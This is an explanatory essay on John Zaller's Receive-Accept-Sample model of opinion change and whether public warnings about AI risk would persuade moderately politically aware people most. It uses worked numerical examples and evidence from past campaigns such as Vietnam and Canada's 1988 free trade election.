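# Political awareness and who can be persuaded about AI risk

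## What are political awareness and the persuadable middle?

Political awareness is how much a person pays attention to politics and understands what they encounter. Attentive people hear more of the arguments in a public debate, but they are also better equipped to reject them. Political scientists have suspected since the 1960s that campaigns may therefore persuade moderately aware people the most. This pattern may also apply to artificial intelligence, where researchers and campaigners warn the public that advanced AI systems could escape human control and do catastrophic harm.

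Suppose several hundred researchers sign such a warning and a newspaper prints it. Dennis skips the news and never sees it. Marta looks at the headlines most mornings. She has no settled view on the matter, and she reads the piece and finds it plausible. Colin follows politics for an hour a day and reads the piece too. He has always disliked government regulation, and he knows that the politicians pressing hardest for controls on AI belong to the party he votes against, so he has a counterargument before he finishes reading.

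Reception means coming across a message and understanding it. Marta and Colin received the warning. Dennis did not, and glancing at it on his phone and mistaking it for a film review would not have counted. Acceptance means adopting a received message as a reason for one's opinion, which Marta did and Colin declined to do. Colin's dislike of regulation is a predisposition, a stable value, interest or party loyalty that inclines a person to accept or reject a message. What he knew about the politicians came from a cueing message, which is information about how an argument relates to people's predispositions, such as which party backs it. The cue need not appear in the article, and Colin may have picked it up weeks before.

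Marta may dislike regulation as much as Colin does. She accepted the warning partly because nobody had told her that it had anything to do with that dislike. If Colin's party had taken up the cause, he might have been its most willing supporter. Attention to politics helps people sort messages into those that fit their values and those that don't, rather than making them stubborn in general.

### From Converse to Zaller

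The idea of a persuadable middle began with Philip Converse, an American political scientist. In *Information Flow and the Stability of Partisan Attitudes* (1962), he observed that people who switch sides between elections often know less about politics than people who don't. This is odd if voters switch because of what they learn about the candidates and the issues. His explanation, as the political scientist John Zaller restated it in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), was that moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade, because they follow a campaign closely enough to hear much of it but lack the sophistication to resist what they hear. People who know almost nothing may not switch, because little of the campaign reaches them.

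The social psychologist William McGuire proposed a similar structure in the late 1960s, in a synthesis of research on attitude change. As Chaiken (1980) described his view, the source, message and audience matter insofar as they affect either reception (attention and comprehension) or yielding (acceptance of what was received). One trait can push the two steps in opposite directions. For example, early experimenters disagreed about whether people with high self-esteem are easier or harder to influence. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues (2005), in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?*, point out that a two-step account allows for both results, since self-esteem makes a person more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Political sophistication works the same way. A change of mind requires both steps, so its probability is the probability of receiving a message, which rises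 with awareness, multiplied by the probability of accepting it once received, which may fall.

Zaller combined these strands in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which gave the Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model its standard form. In the preface, he described most of the book's second half as an elaboration of McGuire's model. He added a single account that traces opinion from the information political elites (politicians, officials, journalists, experts) circulate to the answers ordinary people give interviewers. In the chapter *Information, predispositions, and opinion*, he wrote that every opinion is "a marriage of information and predisposition". Information supplies a picture of the issue, and predisposition supplies a motive for reaching a conclusion about it.

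The teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* states as an axiom that people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only to the extent that they have the contextual information to notice the clash. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) infer that attentive people should be the most likely both to accept messages that suit their values and to reject messages that do not. When an issue has no party labels attached, even attentive people have fewer cues for judging whether a message fits their values. In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), Zaller also extended the model to debates in which two opposing streams of messages reach the public at once, as is usual in politics and increasingly the case with AI.

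### Where a survey answer comes from

The "sample" in Receive-Accept-Sample refers to how people answer an interviewer's question. They draw on what Zaller calls considerations. *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, another chapter of his 1992 book, defines a consideration as any reason that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other. People hold many considerations, many of which conflict. When asked for an opinion, they average the ones that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind more easily.

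*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a teacher who was interviewed twice, a month apart. In May the teacher emphatically favored more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the teacher favored cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools. A different consideration had come to mind first, and nothing in the interviews suggests that the teacher's underlying views had changed.

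Question order can also shift the answers of a whole sample. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73 percent were willing when they had just been asked about letting American reporters into Russia. In Zaller and Feldman's own study, interviewers asked some respondents what had gone through their minds while answering, and the balance of those remarks correlated at about 0.7 with the answer. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, as Zaller and Feldman acknowledge, because people might also produce reasons to suit an answer they have already given.

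If opinions work like this, they can change by degrees. In *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, Zaller described attitude change as a shift in the balance of considerations, which permanently alters how likely a person is to answer one way or the other. Suppose Marta starts with three reasons to be calm about AI and one reason to worry, and answers from whichever comes to mind first. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she says "worried" a quarter of the time. The newspaper piece adds a second reason to worry, which raises the figure to two in five. On the evening she reads it, the figure will be higher still because the new reason is fresh, but some of that increase will fade. An interviewer who calls that evening will therefore overstate the lasting change in her opinion.

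Zaller came to think that he had overrated how much such movement matters politically. Twenty years after the book, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged the core of the model sound but conceded that it chiefly explains the opinions people state in surveys at the prompting of leaders. He had in mind work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that loyal partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. Zaller also thought the book had neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, some of which barely show up in polls until events bring them out. Fear of a new technology could be one of these, in which case the RAS model would be a poor guide to it.

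### Three meanings of "the middle"

When campaigners talk about persuading the middle, they may mean people with moderate political awareness, people with moderate opinions, or people who are unsure. These groups are different, but one person can belong to all three.

A bus mechanic who gets five questions out of ten right on a political quiz has middling awareness, but he holds an extreme opinion with certainty: governments should permanently shut down AI development. A congressional aide gets all ten right, has read both sides for years, and firmly believes that AI calls for about as much caution as aviation does. She marks the midpoint on a scale of worry about AI and will mark it again next year. Her opinion is in the middle, but she is well informed and sure of it. A retired cook has low awareness, with one question right, and ticks "very worried" at the far end of the scale, but he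 is unsure of his answer and says he was more or less guessing.

Surveys can badly mix up the last two groups. Zaller and Feldman reprint answers from a panel of Americans who placed themselves on a seven-point scale about relations with Russia in January 1980 and again in June. Respondents could also say they had not thought about the issue. In January, about 18 percent chose the midpoint and about 9 percent were unsure. Only about a fifth of those at the midpoint chose it again in June, while roughly two-fifths had moved to the side that favored cooperation. Some of the January moderates presumably held a considered view like the aide's. Many cannot have held their position very firmly, and one interview would not have shown who belonged to which group.

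People can be unsure about an issue because they have no considerations to draw on, or because they have many that conflict. Political scientists call the second state ambivalence, and it is common. When Zaller and Feldman's interviewers made people stop and think about an issue before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some sign of it. Fournier and colleagues treat ambivalence as a separate variable from political knowledge because many well-informed voters are ambivalent too. This complicates the simple picture in which knowledge makes people resist persuasion, because a well-informed person who is ambivalent can receive a message and still be open to it.

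For a campaign, a persuadable person is someone on whom a message has a larger than average effect. Researchers measure this effect, called the treatment effect, by comparing people who got the message with similar people who did not. Belonging to one of the three groups does not by definition make someone persuadable. The aide may be the hardest of the three to persuade, even though her opinion is moderate.

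### Measuring awareness

Political surveys contain several possible measures of awareness. In the measures appendix to his 1992 book, Zaller listed participation in politics, stated interest, use of the news media, education, and neutral factual knowledge. He found no agreement among scholars about which was best. He tested the measures across many datasets and reported that the effects researchers attribute to awareness can depend greatly on how they measure it. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter also complained that their discipline had no generally accepted knowledge scale, and they set out to build a better one.

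Most work in this tradition measures political awareness with a factual quiz. Typical questions ask which party controls the House of Representatives, or what office a named politician holds. The quiz is used as a sign of broader knowledge, since someone who knows these facts probably knows much else about politics. The facts themselves aren't thought to make people easier or harder to persuade. According to Fournier and colleagues, Zaller's research showed that such knowledge is a much better predictor of whether people take in the news than education or media use is. They explain that taking in the news requires comprehension as well as exposure. Someone can watch the evening news every day and retain very little.

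Dobrzynska and Blais compared three measures of political awareness using data from the 1988 Canadian election, which was dominated by a free trade agreement with the United States. The measures were an index based mostly on knowledge of candidates and issues, a scale of attention to campaign news, and a question about interest in politics. They counted a voter as having received the parties' messages if the voter could say which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. In the top third of the knowledge index, 65 percent could do so, compared with 30 percent in the bottom third, and the gap persisted after Dobrzynska and Blais controlled for attention and interest. The comparison somewhat favors the index, since it uses one kind of political knowledge to predict another.

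Self-reports are also weak because, like other survey answers, they depend on what comes to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment in which people were less likely to call themselves interested in politics just after an interviewer had asked them about obscure issues. The questions had reminded them how much they did not know, though their interest had hardly changed. Respondents also lack a common standard, so "a good deal of attention" may mean ten minutes a day to one person and two hours to another.

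A quiz score is middling only relative to the other people in the sample, so a middling score among newspaper subscribers may be a high one among the general public. Delli Carpini also notes, in *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, that average levels of knowledge hide important differences between groups.

A more basic problem for AI is that political awareness differs from AI awareness, which is how much a person has heard or knows about AI. A machine-learning engineer may have very high AI awareness but such low political awareness that they can't name a single senator. A student who uses a chatbot every day may also have high AI awareness, yet never have heard the argument that such systems could escape human control. Surveys are needed to find out how many people have heard that case for AI risk. The two kinds of awareness may affect different steps of the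 model. Knowing about AI probably makes a person more likely to receive a warning about it, whereas political knowledge gives people like Colin the party cues that help them reject one.

The hypothesis to test is that public warnings about AI risk change opinion most among people with moderate political awareness, who are more likely to receive the warnings than inattentive people and less ready to resist them than attentive people.

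## Why would moderately informed people change their minds most?

The case for the persuadable middle rests on multiplying the chance of reception by the chance of acceptance. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reprints the equation from Zaller's 1992 book:

Pr(Change) = Pr(Reception) × Pr(Acceptance | Reception)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second probability describes only people who received the message. If either probability is close to zero, so is the product. This is the case for Dennis, who never sees the warning about AI, and for Colin, who rejects it. Marta's product is higher because neither of her probabilities is close to zero.

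"Change" here means only that a person adds a consideration. Marta changed when the newspaper piece gave her a second reason to worry, even though she would still have given the calm answer on most days.

### Two curves and one peak

The equation yields a peak only if the two probabilities move in opposite directions as awareness rises. Reception rises, and acceptance falls among people whose predispositions clash with the message. A convenient way to draw both is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between zero and one:

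reception = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₀ + r × awareness)))

acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ − b × awareness)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The positive slopes r and b set how steeply reception rises and acceptance falls as awareness increases. The constants r₀ and b₀ set the height of each curve at zero awareness. A louder message has a higher r₀.

Now take a small step up the awareness scale. On a logistic curve, reception grows in proportion to its current level at the rate r(1 − reception), while acceptance shrinks at the rate b(1 − acceptance). The chance of change goes up as long as the first rate is the larger. In calculus terms, its slope is reception × acceptance × [r(1 − reception) − b(1 − acceptance)], which is zero where

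r(1 − reception) = b(1 − acceptance)

Only one point on the scale satisfies this condition. At the bottom, hardly anyone receives the message, so the left side is close to r, and nearly everyone who receives it accepts it, so the right side is close to zero. Further up, the left side steadily falls toward zero and the right side steadily rises toward b, so they cross once. Below the crossing, extra attention means many more people hear the message, and it adds little resistance. Above the crossing, most people have already heard the message, so extra attention mainly gives them reasons to reject it.

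The curve for opinion change can have a single peak without that peak falling at moderate awareness. If the reception and acceptance curves are equally steep, the peak is where reception equals acceptance, which could be at any level of awareness. The curves also extend indefinitely in both directions, while real people cover only a limited range. If the peak lies below the least aware person in the country, change falls steadily with awareness across the whole public, and if it lies above the most aware person, change rises steadily.

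### A worked example

Suppose a survey firm sorts the public into five equal groups by their scores on a political quiz, and a warning about AI then circulates in the press. The reception and acceptance figures below are invented, and the last column is their product.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
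| Middle | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| High | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Of every hundred people in the lowest group, ten receive the warning and eight of them accept it. In the highest group, ninety receive it and nine of them accept it. Almost the same number change their minds in each group, but the number is low in the first because few people receive the warning, and in the second because few of those who receive it accept it. A pollster who saw only how many people changed their minds could not tell which reason applied.

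These figures roughly follow logistic curves with r at about 1.1 and b at about 0.9 per step between groups, so the peak condition can be checked by hand. In the low group, the left side is 1.1 × 0.70 = 0.77 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so change is still rising. In the middle group, the two sides are 0.50 and 0.45, which puts the peak just above that group. In the high group, they are 0.28 and 0.68, so change is falling.

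The pattern would be hard to see in a survey. If everyone who accepts the warning becomes 15 percentage points more likely to answer "worried", as Marta did, the share giving that answer rises by about four points in the middle group and a little over one point in the groups at either end. A poll of 1,000 people has 200 in each group, so each group's figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Such a poll could easily miss a real peak or show one that came from chance.

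### Louder messages, forced exposure and no resistance

The same five groups respond very differently when one condition changes. In the table below, each column after the first two changes either reception or acceptance, but not both.

| Political awareness | Original example | Intense campaign | Forced exposure | No added resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
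| Low | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| High | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Message intensity is how loudly and often a message circulates, and so how easily an inattentive person receives it. The intense campaign raises reception to 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 across the five groups, which moves the peak in opinion change down to the low group. Nearly all the extra change comes from people who would otherwise have missed the message. The campaign wins over forty more people in every hundred in the lowest group and fewer than one more in the highest, where almost everyone had already heard it. If the message were very faint, with reception of only 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.55, the peak would move up to the high group, because few people in the three groups below it would have heard the message and the highest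 group would still reject most of what it heard.

In a forced-exposure experiment, everyone in the treated group is shown the message, usually on a screen in the middle of a survey. Reception is then close to 1 for all five groups, so the product of reception and acceptance is about equal to acceptance, and change falls steadily from 0.80 in the least aware group to 0.10 in the most aware. The least attentive people therefore look like the most promising audience, though only a tenth of them would have come across the message outside the experiment. This design can test whether acceptance falls with awareness, but if it does, the results cannot show the middle peak.

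Even that assumes the figure of 0.80 applies to everyone in the lowest group. It originally described only the tenth who received the warning on their own, and the other nine-tenths may be different. Some of them avoid the news because they distrust it, and they could well reject a warning that a researcher shows them.

In the last column, acceptance is 0.50 for everybody. Attentive people have no more reason to object than anyone else, perhaps because no party has taken a side. Since only reception varies, change rises with awareness, from 0.05 to 0.45.

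American elections roughly match these patterns. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, an archived set of unsigned graduate-student notes on the 1992 book, the least aware people are easiest to influence when information is very intense, as in presidential elections. Moderately aware people are easiest to influence when messages are moderately intense and party loyalties are in play, as in contested House elections. The most aware are easiest to influence early in a primary campaign, when all the candidates belong to the same party and partisanship gives no reason to reject any of them.

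The example assumed that acceptance falls with awareness for everyone, as it would if the public were made up of people like Colin. Suppose instead that half of each group has predispositions that favor the warning, and that these supporters accept it at a rate of 0.80 whatever their awareness. The share of supporters who change their minds then rises from 0.08 in the least aware group to 0.72 in the most aware. Change among opponents still peaks at middle levels of awareness, but the average across both halves rises throughout, from 0.08 to about 0.40. An analyst who pools the two halves will conclude that attentive people are the most persuadable, which is false for the half who are opponents. In practice the rise may be smaller, because many attentive supporters will have accepted the argument before the campaign began.

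### When the other side answers

Campaigns usually face opposing messages. In *Two-sided information flows*, Zaller (1992) models a dominant message that pushes most of the public one way and a less prominent one that partly counteracts it. One of his examples is the Iran–Contra affair, the scandal over the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Most of the news was bad for the president, but some Republican senators defended him, and Zaller thought their remarks may have kept Reagan's approval ratings from falling further.

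Suppose the intense campaign above is the loud message and the original example is the quiet one opposing it. In the lowest awareness group, 60 percent of people hear the loud message and 10 percent hear the quiet one. In the highest group, 98 percent hear the loud message and 90 percent hear the quiet one. Inattentive people hear what amounts to a one-sided debate and drift toward the louder side whatever their values. Attentive people hear both sides and can pick the one that suits them, so they split. A quiet message therefore mostly keeps attentive people who were already inclined to agree with it from changing their minds.

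*Bringing Converse Back In* uses the term "differential information flow" to mean that some of a campaign's messages reach further into the electorate than others. Zaller used the idea to explain why long-serving members of the House win huge majorities in weakly contested races but cannot keep them against a serious challenger. In a weak contest, few voters hear much from the challenger.

Moderately informed people can change their minds twice as the balance of arguments shifts over time. In a passage about the Vietnam War that Enns quotes, Zaller wrote that moderately aware people were slow to back the war because the early arguments for it had not reached them. They came to support it as those arguments grew louder, then began to turn against it when the antiwar message became loud enough to reach them too. The least informed were late to do both.

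Enns thinks this account is wrong about what people hear. Suppose thirty messages about an issue circulate, twenty liberal and ten conservative. An unaware person with a 0.1 chance of receiving each message will hear about three on average, two of them liberal. An aware person with a 0.9 chance will hear about twenty-seven, eighteen of them liberal. For both, about two-thirds of the messages they hear are liberal. If opinion depends on the proportion of messages on each side, the chance of reception cancels out, and the most and least aware should change their minds at the same time and in the same direction. Aware people only get a more accurate sense of the balance, since someone who hears just three of the thirty messages will hear three liberal ones more than a quarter of the time.

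Zaller's account of how people answer surveys supports this objection. In Wikisum's summary, the probability of a liberal answer is L / (L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations in a person's mind. Someone with two liberal considerations out of three is therefore as likely to give a liberal answer as someone with eighteen out of twenty-seven. If people started with empty minds and accepted everything they heard, Enns's result would follow from the RAS model.

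The effect of awareness then depends largely on whether repetition counts. With Enns's numbers, an unaware person has an 88 percent chance of hearing the liberal side at least once and a 65 percent chance of hearing the conservative side. An aware person is almost certain to hear both. If the tenth repetition of an argument adds as much as the first, both people take in the same balance of arguments. If only the first hearing matters, the aware person takes in an even balance and the unaware person a tilted one, as Zaller's model requires. Repetition probably adds something, but less each time. If so, awareness still affects reception, but less than the simple model implies.

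Enns also doubts that reception is as demanding as political scientists suppose. People who forget the facts in a news story may still retain an impression that things are getting better or worse. When American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of Al-Qaeda in Iraq, many people did not know who he was but could still tell from the headlines that the news was good. If an impression is enough, inattentive people receive more than a knowledge quiz would suggest. The reception curve is then flatter, and the smaller r moves the peak down the awareness scale. The argument works better for war news than for a claim about how future AI systems might behave, because such a claim is hard to reduce to good or bad news without losing its content.

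### New issues and familiar ones

In *Tests of the one-message model*, Zaller (1992) treats both the familiarity of an issue and the intensity of the message as influences on who changes their mind. In Dobrzynska and Blais's summary of the theory, awareness has less effect when a message is intense and familiar, because even inattentive people then receive it and can connect it to their values.

Abortion is a familiar issue in the United States. Someone who can't name a senator may still know which side they are on, and may reject an opposing argument as quickly as a political expert would. In the model, acceptance among opponents is therefore low at every level of awareness. If it were 0.10 for everyone and the campaign were intense, change would range from 0.06 in the least aware group to about 0.10 in the most aware. Few people would change their minds, and awareness would make little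 difference to who did.

A new argument also has less effect on people who already know many. Marta started with only four reasons, so one new one raised her chance of answering "worried" by fifteen points. If she had been arguing about AI for years and had collected fifteen reasons to be calm and five to worry, the same newspaper piece would have raised that chance from 25 percent to about 29. Bayesian accounts of opinion reach a similar conclusion, because they treat a firm view as one with a lot of earlier evidence behind it.

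On a new issue, people have fewer considerations and may not know which side their party is on. Attentive people hear the argument first and have little basis for resisting it, so change should rise with awareness, as in the last column of the table. Once party leaders take sides, attentive opponents learn to resist, and the largest change shifts toward people with moderate awareness. The same message could therefore work best on the most attentive people one year and on moderately attentive people a few years later.

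Dobrzynska and Blais question the role of obscurity in Zaller's account. His resistance axiom holds that people resist an uncongenial argument only if they have the information to see that it conflicts with their values. Dobrzynska and Blais call this "true by definition", but it is unclear how often people lack that information. Zaller thought that politics is usually obscure enough for awareness to matter. Dobrzynska and Blais concluded from the 1988 Canadian free trade election that when an issue dominates a campaign, anyone attentive enough to receive the parties' messages can also tell which ones fit their values. If they are right, the acceptance curve flattens once an issue becomes important, and there is no longer a reason to expect moderately informed people to change their minds most.

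*John Zaller's RAS Model* states the reception axiom in terms of a person's "cognitive engagement with an issue", which general political knowledge may not track on a new technical issue like AI. A machine-learning engineer who knows little about politics might have a 0.90 chance of receiving a warning about AI and, because she has missed every party cue, a 0.80 chance of accepting it. Her chance of change is 0.72, far above that of the middle group in the example, yet a political quiz would place her in the lowest group. With enough people like her, a plot of change against political awareness could show no peak, even if the equation held for every individual.

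### Could any result count against the model?

The model is hard to refute because it allows attitude change to peak, rise or fall as awareness increases. Dobrzynska and Blais raise this problem about their own test, which examined a debate over a free trade agreement. They expected the debate's intensity to weaken the effect of awareness and its technical, unfamiliar subject to restore it, so they predicted a fairly strong effect. But awareness did not strengthen the link between people's predispositions and their opinions of the agreement. A defender of the model could reply that the debate must have been familiar after all. Dobrzynska and Blais warn that because nobody has defined intensity and familiarity precisely, it may be too easy to decide after seeing the results that the context was the kind that produces them.

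An analyst who is free to choose all four adjustable numbers in a pair of logistic curves (r, r₀, b and b₀) can match almost any smooth hump or slope, and the example has only five groups to fit. Opinion data alone cannot determine the four numbers, because they show only the share of people who hear the message multiplied by the share of those who accept it. A change of 0.20 might come from a group in which 25 percent hear the message and 80 percent of those accept it, or from one in which 80 percent hear it and 25 percent of those accept it, and a campaign should treat these two groups very differently.

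Still, the model rules out some results. Among people who share a predisposition, a single message cannot have its largest effects at both ends of the awareness scale and its smallest in the middle. This is a weak test, since few people would have expected that pattern anyway. Comparing effects across conditions is a stricter test. A more intense message raises reception at every level of awareness, which lowers the left side of the peak condition, so the peak can move down the scale but not up. The model would be wrong if a louder campaign shifted the largest change toward more attentive people while their resistance stayed the same.

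Such comparisons are informative only if researchers measure intensity and cues before they look at opinions. Zaller's chapter on the one-message model partly meets this standard. To show that the model's early successes were not luck, he derives different patterns of change for intense and quiet messages and for familiar and unfamiliar issues. His examples include foreign wars, presidential approval and racial attitudes, and he warns readers that he skips from one to another. That variety helps his case, but it also means he could have chosen examples that fit the model. In 2012, Zaller wrote that the core model still works well "if properly applied", which is a reasonable qualification as long as someone can say what proper application is before the results come in.

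Enns offers one way to measure messages independently of opinion. He used a dataset of 6,484 events related to Vietnam that the *New York Times* reported between 1966 and 1975. For each survey, he calculated the share of supportive messages among all supportive and opposing messages in the previous thirty days. This let him test whether opinion followed the news without inferring the news from opinion. He found that the most and least educated Americans changed their views of the president's handling of the war largely in tandem. That result fits poorly with Zaller's account of who moves first. But a share measures only the balance of messages, not their volume. A month with ten supportive stories out of twenty gets the same score as a month with a hundred out of two hundred. Testing what the model implies about intensity requires the counts as well.

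Stating a theory mathematically can help because it makes the assumptions explicit and prevents anyone from quietly redefining terms partway through an argument. *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (Diermeier and Schnabel, 2025) builds a mathematical theory on Zaller's book and shows that it accounts for many of his findings, as well as for priming, framing and the effects of slanted media. That breadth is useful, but a theory can fit many known results without making a new prediction that could prove wrong.

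Experiments offer the most direct check, because the researcher decides who sees the message and which cues come with it. If everyone reads a warning about AI with a clear statement that one party backs it and the other opposes it, acceptance among the opposing party's supporters should fall as political awareness rises. But a cue this plain may also alert the least attentive and flatten the curve. A better design would omit the statement and rely on cues participants already know from the news, after a separate survey confirms that attentive people know them and inattentive people do not. If attentive supporters of the opposing party then accepted the warning as readily as inattentive ones, the message's intensity could not explain the result, since everyone had read it. The model's claim that awareness helps people resist such messages would have failed under the conditions most favorable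 to it.

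## Has the middle moved most on other political issues?

Researchers have mostly looked for the persuadable middle in opinion surveys taken while a government or a candidate was trying to win people over. These surveys suit the model because reception varies in them as it does in ordinary life. But nobody controls who hears what, so researchers have to infer it from how much each person knows about politics.

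### Brazil, Congress and Vietnam

Brazil under military rule is an unusually simple case because the government dominated the media and sent the public something close to a single message. In *Sources of Popular Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, Barbara Geddes and John Zaller (1989) analyzed interviews with Brazilians from the early 1970s and found that support for the regime's positions was highest among people with middling political awareness. They argued that inattentive people missed much of the official line, while the most attentive could resist it. But the interviews recorded how much support people expressed, not whether anyone had changed their mind. Brazil's economy was also booming, and people in the middle of the awareness scale may have backed the generals because they were doing well under them.

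In the United States, Zaller studied defectors, people who identify with one party but vote for the other party's candidate. A Democrat who votes for a Republican member of Congress has probably heard something in that member's favor and accepted it. *Bringing Converse Back In* applied this reasoning to House, presidential and primary elections, and Zaller's 1992 book developed it further. The evidence that defection peaks among moderately aware voters was weaker than the theory suggests. At one point in the book's discussion of elections, Zaller acknowledged "only slight evidence" that defection drops among highly aware voters, as it should if they resist the other party's messages. Well-informed partisans do defect less often than poorly informed ones, but that may be because they have heard more good reasons to stay with their party and are weighing arguments, rather than because of the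 party loyalty that the model uses to explain their resistance.

Zaller's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller calls this a crossover pattern and also reports it for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination contest between Gary Hart and Walter Mondale and for defections to the incumbent's party in congressional elections. People thinking the war through for themselves could explain a split between well-informed liberals and conservatives more easily than a split among liberals. Zaller's explanation is that the new antiwar message had so far reached only the well informed.

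Even this case depends on who counts as a liberal. Zaller sorted people by questions such as whether military strength or negotiation is the better way to keep the peace. Someone who had just heard bad news from Vietnam might have given a dovish answer to that question as well as to the one about the war. But he got the same pattern when he sorted people by how warmly they felt toward liberals and conservatives. In 2012, he accepted the political scientist Paul Goren's objection that such feelings are a poor guide to the values of poorly informed people. The objection matters less here, because the crossing was between moderately and highly informed liberals.

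### Cases where the ends of the scale moved

On several other issues, the most attentive people moved furthest. Abortion was not a party issue in the United States until activists made it one, and the parties then moved apart on it over the 1980s and 1990s. Zaller cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who used interviews with the same people in 1982 and 1997. The correlation between party loyalty and views on abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22 in the whole sample and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found something similar in the 1990s. Highly informed partisans who cared little about abortion brought their views into line with their party's, while those who cared more sometimes changed party instead. They found no systematic change among the less informed.

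Partisan opinion on the federal budget deficit even reversed. In a 2007 survey, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem. In a 2011 survey, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to. Both times, the gap between the parties was widest among well-informed people. This fits the model, since each side was hearing a message that suited it, but a campaign following the rule "persuade the middle" would have focused on the wrong people.

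The least aware can also move furthest. The National Annenberg Election Survey interviewed the same voters before and after the 2004 presidential election, and its interviewers rated how informed each voter seemed. Attitudes shifted most among voters with low ratings. Priming, in which a campaign makes an issue count for more in people's choice of candidate, was stronger among the better informed. Ideology, gay marriage and the Iraq war gained weight in their choices but gained little or none among the least aware. Across research on campaigns, some studies find the largest effects among unaware voters, some find them among aware voters, and some find hardly any difference. Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating priming and persuasion as one thing. The model also predicts that a message as prominent as a presidential campaign will persuade the least aware most.

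The run-up to the Iraq war is a harder case for Zaller's model. In a national survey from the fall of 2002, 54 percent of Americans favored military action. The Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress wanted the war, but some of the best-informed Republicans in the survey resisted it. The political scientists Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus thought their resistance damaged the model and suggested that skeptical news reports had caused it. Zaller replied that the model could accommodate these Republicans "rather easily". He added age, gender and attitudes to immigration as further sources of resistance, and found that older women with moderate views on immigration resisted more than young men who were hostile to it.

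He also recognized that a model that can produce so many patterns may explain very little. He wrote that in cases like Iraq the model "isn't doing any real explanation, but it isn't suffering damage either". He thought stricter tests were possible where messages changed over time or researchers measured opinions twice. By that standard, the Vietnam crossover is substantial evidence for the model, while the Iraq survey provides almost no evidence for or against it.

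### Canada's free trade election

The 1988 Canadian election allowed one of these stricter tests. The Canadian Election Study interviewed 3,609 voters during the campaign, about 80 on each of 47 days. The daily samples were comparable, so differences between early and late interviews show how opinion moved. Dobrzynska and Blais tested reception and acceptance separately, which Zaller had not done.

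Aware voters knew more about where the parties stood, but their lead did not grow during the campaign, even though an intense debate about a new and technical agreement should have given attentive people more to learn. The results for acceptance fit Zaller's theory even less well, because aware voters' opinions of the agreement were not more closely tied to their predispositions. The small differences that Dobrzynska and Blais estimated were in the opposite direction from the one Zaller predicted, and could easily have arisen by chance.

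Dobrzynska and Blais then looked at 828 voters whose party loyalty or wariness of the United States inclined them against free trade. These voters had heard both sides, and the model implies that the most aware would turn against the agreement most sharply. They estimated the probability of supporting the agreement at the start and end of the campaign.

| Political awareness | Support on the first day | Support on the last day | Fall |
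|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| High | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Support fell most among the least aware voters and least among the most aware. These differences matter less than they seem to, because support nearly disappeared in every group, and it fell furthest among the least aware mainly because it started highest there. Awareness made little difference, which counts against the model. Not all of the lost support became opposition. The probability that a highly aware voter had no opinion doubled over the campaign, from 0.12 to 0.24, which Dobrzynska and Blais interpret as ambivalence.

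The table leaves out everyone who missed the parties' messages. About half of people received them overall, including 30 percent of the bottom third of the awareness scale and 65 percent of the top third. If people who missed the messages did not change, and if those rates also held for voters inclined against free trade, support would have fallen by roughly 20 points in the low group, 31 in the middle and 36 in the high. This rough calculation gives no sign of a peak in the middle. However, these voters were moving toward a view that suited them. The prediction of a middle peak applies to people whom a message pulls away from their predispositions, and the table does not isolate them.

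Another doubt is that Dobrzynska and Blais measured predispositions partly by whether a voter wanted closer ties with the United States, which is close to asking about free trade itself. Even an inattentive voter could connect the two. But Dobrzynska and Blais got substantially similar results when they used party loyalty alone, so the measure probably does not account for their finding.

### How much of the difference is noise?

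In *Political Sophistication and Policy Reasoning* (2004), Goren reached a similar conclusion from thirteen cases, so the Canadian result may not be unusual. He examined how closely people's general values, such as belief in equal opportunity, matched their opinions on policies. Once he corrected for measurement error, the link was about as strong among poorly informed people as among well-informed people.

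Measurement error can hide a real relationship, just as a bathroom scale that reads twenty pounds too high one day and twenty too low the next can hide a successful diet. If inattentive people give more erratic answers, their values and opinions will look only loosely connected, even if the underlying connection is strong. Survey answers are erratic. Zaller examined 1,352 Americans who were asked the same seven-point question about government services in 1990 and 1992. Only 22 percent gave the same answer both times. Another 32 percent changed position but stayed on the same side or near the middle, 17 percent moved further, and the rest had no opinion at least once.

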